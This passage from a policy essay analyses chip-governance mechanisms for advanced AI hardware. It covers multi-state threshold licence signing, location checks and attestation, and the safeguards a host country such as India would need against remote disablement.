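A licence would be less threatening if no single state could withhold it. Suppose five states each hold a signing key, and a chip accepts a licence with any three of their signatures. If the United States and one other state refuse to sign, the remaining three can still renew the licence. Renewals stop only if at least three states refuse. If the chip required four signatures instead, any two states could stop renewals.

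When n states hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, the number of refusals that stops renewals is

r = n − k + 1

Aarne and Petrie give the blocking share as n − k, but it should be n − k + 1. The choice of k also determines how well the licence enforces a limit. A state that breaks the agreement needs k signatures to keep its chips running, and it can provide one itself if it holds a key.

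| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals that stop renewals | Partners a violator with a key needs | Chance of an accidental stop within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 95% |

The last column is an illustration that assumes monthly licences and a 5% chance each month that any given state fails to sign on time because of an ordinary fault.

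With five key holders, the number of signatures needed to license the chips (k) and the number of refusals needed to block a licence (r) always add up to six. Requiring one more state to join a refusal therefore means a violator needs one fewer signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, which is the first row of the table. This gives a host the best protection against coercion, but one friendly government could keep a violator's chips running. Adding more key holders can improve both protections. With nine holders and five required signatures, five states must refuse together to block a licence, and a violator needs four partners to get one. However, nine governments would take longer to agree.

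The states' independence matters more than their number. If the five were the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and India, Washington would have to persuade only two allies to join it in refusing a license. If the other four were China, India, France and Brazil, they would be much harder to persuade, but Washington would probably reject a group in which three of them could license a smuggler's chips.

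Firmware needs the same protection. If Nvidia could install an update with its signature alone, it could replace the five keys with one.

Setting different approval thresholds for different decisions avoids part of the trade-off. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approving state must sign a new rule, but a majority can extend the existing rules. If India were one of five approvers, it could veto a new restriction, and chips would stop working only if three states refused an extension. Three states could abuse this by publicly agreeing to a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major powers, with smaller states sharing a seat, so South Korea might not get its own veto.

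*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require several parties to sign before a frontier training run could begin. Unlike the "pause button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, a refusal to sign would block the run without affecting a hospital's chips. But this narrower control would work only if the chips could detect a disguised training run, a problem that is still unsolved.

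The designs change a host's position in different ways.

| Design | What the supplier learns | Who can stop the chip | Who holds the keys | What the host can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared landmarks | The chip's rough location | No change | No change | The servers it runs |
| Regional reports | Whether the chip is in a permitted region | No change | No change | Little more than before |
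| FlexHEG, verification only | What the owner agrees to prove | Nobody gains this power | Each guarantee processor, made under joint oversight | The guarantee processor |
| FlexHEG with enforced rules | Little, if the device checks the rules itself | States that can block an update or extension | Several states sign the rules | The guarantee processor |
| Taps and sensors | Hashes or power readings | No change | The checks need no chip keys | The added devices |
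| Divided licence keys | Which chips need renewal | Any group large enough to block a licence | Several states | Little more than before |

### Verification in exchange for access

Better access to chips might give a host a reason to accept monitoring, which a safer design alone does not. The host would accept location checks, and in return the United States would let it buy chips without a separate licence decision for each sale. O'Gara and colleagues think location reports could help keep sales to third countries open, but they warn that removing existing controls might require extremely high confidence. Baker and colleagues add that American companies could sell more if verification replaced bans on whole countries.

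The bargain would be worth more to Brazil than to India. Brazil could escape the licence requirement of November 2026, whereas India generally needs no licence and would only gain protection against needing one later. India's bargaining power is also shrinking, because Nvidia plans to make Indian neoclouds report their chips' locations anyway, without guaranteeing supply in return. India would have more to offer if it first required its own approval before such data left the country.

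Some versions of the bargain offer a host less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests selling chips with limited networking to states that could not otherwise buy advanced ones. A hospital could use these chips, but a company such as Sarvam could not easily train a large model on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes adoption as a bigger obstacle than engineering and suggests that development banks could help pay for controlled chips in health systems, farm advice services and schools. It would be reasonable to try location checks in health systems, but licences that can expire would be dangerous there because the chips could stop working if a licence were not renewed.

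To be credible, the bargain would need a written supply guarantee with quantities and dates. The US government can promise to allow a sale, but Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips, so India would also need a contract with Nvidia. India could also ask for spares. At the failure rate assumed earlier, 1,000 spare chips would cover the IndiaAI Mission's losses for nearly six years.

The agreement would also have to rule out remote disablement and other measures with the same effect, such as licences that expire, region locking, compulsory updates that restrict use, and revoking the attestation certificates of a whole country's chips. If it banned only a "kill switch", Washington could comply and still stop India's chips from working.

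American data centres should follow the same rules. A cluster in Virginia would answer the same timed challenges as one in Mumbai, and India or a neutral body would see the results. American officials would be less likely to demand hourly workload data from India if American companies had to provide it too. Neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's tracking requirement would cover data centres in the United States.

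If a chip failed a check, the host would need notice and a chance to appeal. The host might have 30 days to produce the chip or explain the failure, such as a broken cable. A panel that neither government controlled could then decide whether future sales should stop. The host's other chips would keep working throughout.

Finally, the agreement should have an end date, perhaps after three years, so that the governments have to review it as chips change. The duty to report should end on the same date, even for chips already installed, because otherwise the host would have accepted indefinite monitoring in return for a temporary supply of chips.

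Even with all these terms, the United States could refuse to sell India the next generation of chips or attach new conditions to the sale. India's old chips would keep working, but its share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly. India could reserve the right to stop its chips from answering landmarks if deliveries ended. Washington could then no longer verify where those chips were, but India would probably lose more. A joint agreement with the European Union, South Korea and Brazil would make a refusal more expensive for the United States and Nvidia.

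### Testing the three kinds of control

Location checks can meet these terms for most civilian chips. Requiring two of three landmarks to agree would prevent either government from falsifying results alone, and delaying the chip's reply would hide its exact location. When the agreement ends, the host can stop the checks by blocking the challenges on its own network, so the chip needs no new mechanism for this. Disconnected military sites would need an exemption or inspections led by the host.

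Attestation is more useful to hosts but harder to fit to the terms. Chip makers can revoke certificates even if India runs its own verifier, so India would need notice of any revocation and an independent decision before any countrywide one. With those safeguards, it could reasonably accept attestation of a chip's identity and firmware. Proofs about workloads reveal more, so India should give them only for very large training runs, and only if the United States does the same. The end date also offers less protection here, because a hospital that has built its service around attestation cannot easily stop using it.

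Usage controls mostly fail the test. Licences issued from Washington and direct disablement both break the ban on stopping chips remotely, and advance notice helps little if the chips stop before an appeal is decided. A fixed limit on linking chips is more tolerable because the supplier needs no further power after the sale. It could suit a hospital that does not want a large cluster. Licences that require three of five signatures could suit a treaty on the largest training runs, if ordinary work could continue without a licence.

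These safeguards may not be enough, mainly because India could not verify that the chips comply. An agreement can ban remote disablement, but no Indian agency can search a chip's 80 billion transistors for a hidden command. India would be relying on a promise from the United States, the government it wanted protection against. Location checks could also help the United States apply pressure without disabling any chips, since an accurate count of India's chips would help American officials judge how long the country could withstand an export ban. The terms of the agreement might not last either, as the short life of the Diffusion Rule suggests.

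The US government also has reasons to reject a shared design, because evasion becomes easier when India runs some of the landmarks, when reports do not reveal a chip's city, or when other states can renew licences. American officials might therefore accept only the versions that India would refuse.

Much of this argument also applies to chips without declared controls. India already buys chips that it cannot fully inspect, Nvidia signs their firmware, and the United States can stop the next delivery. Refusing a timed location check would keep some information from the United States but leave those dangers in place, and India might lose supply. The argument is much stronger against licences, because they would let the issuer stop lawful work by doing nothing. It is also strong for a weapons laboratory, where even a small risk of a hidden function could justify using slower, Indian-designed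 chips.
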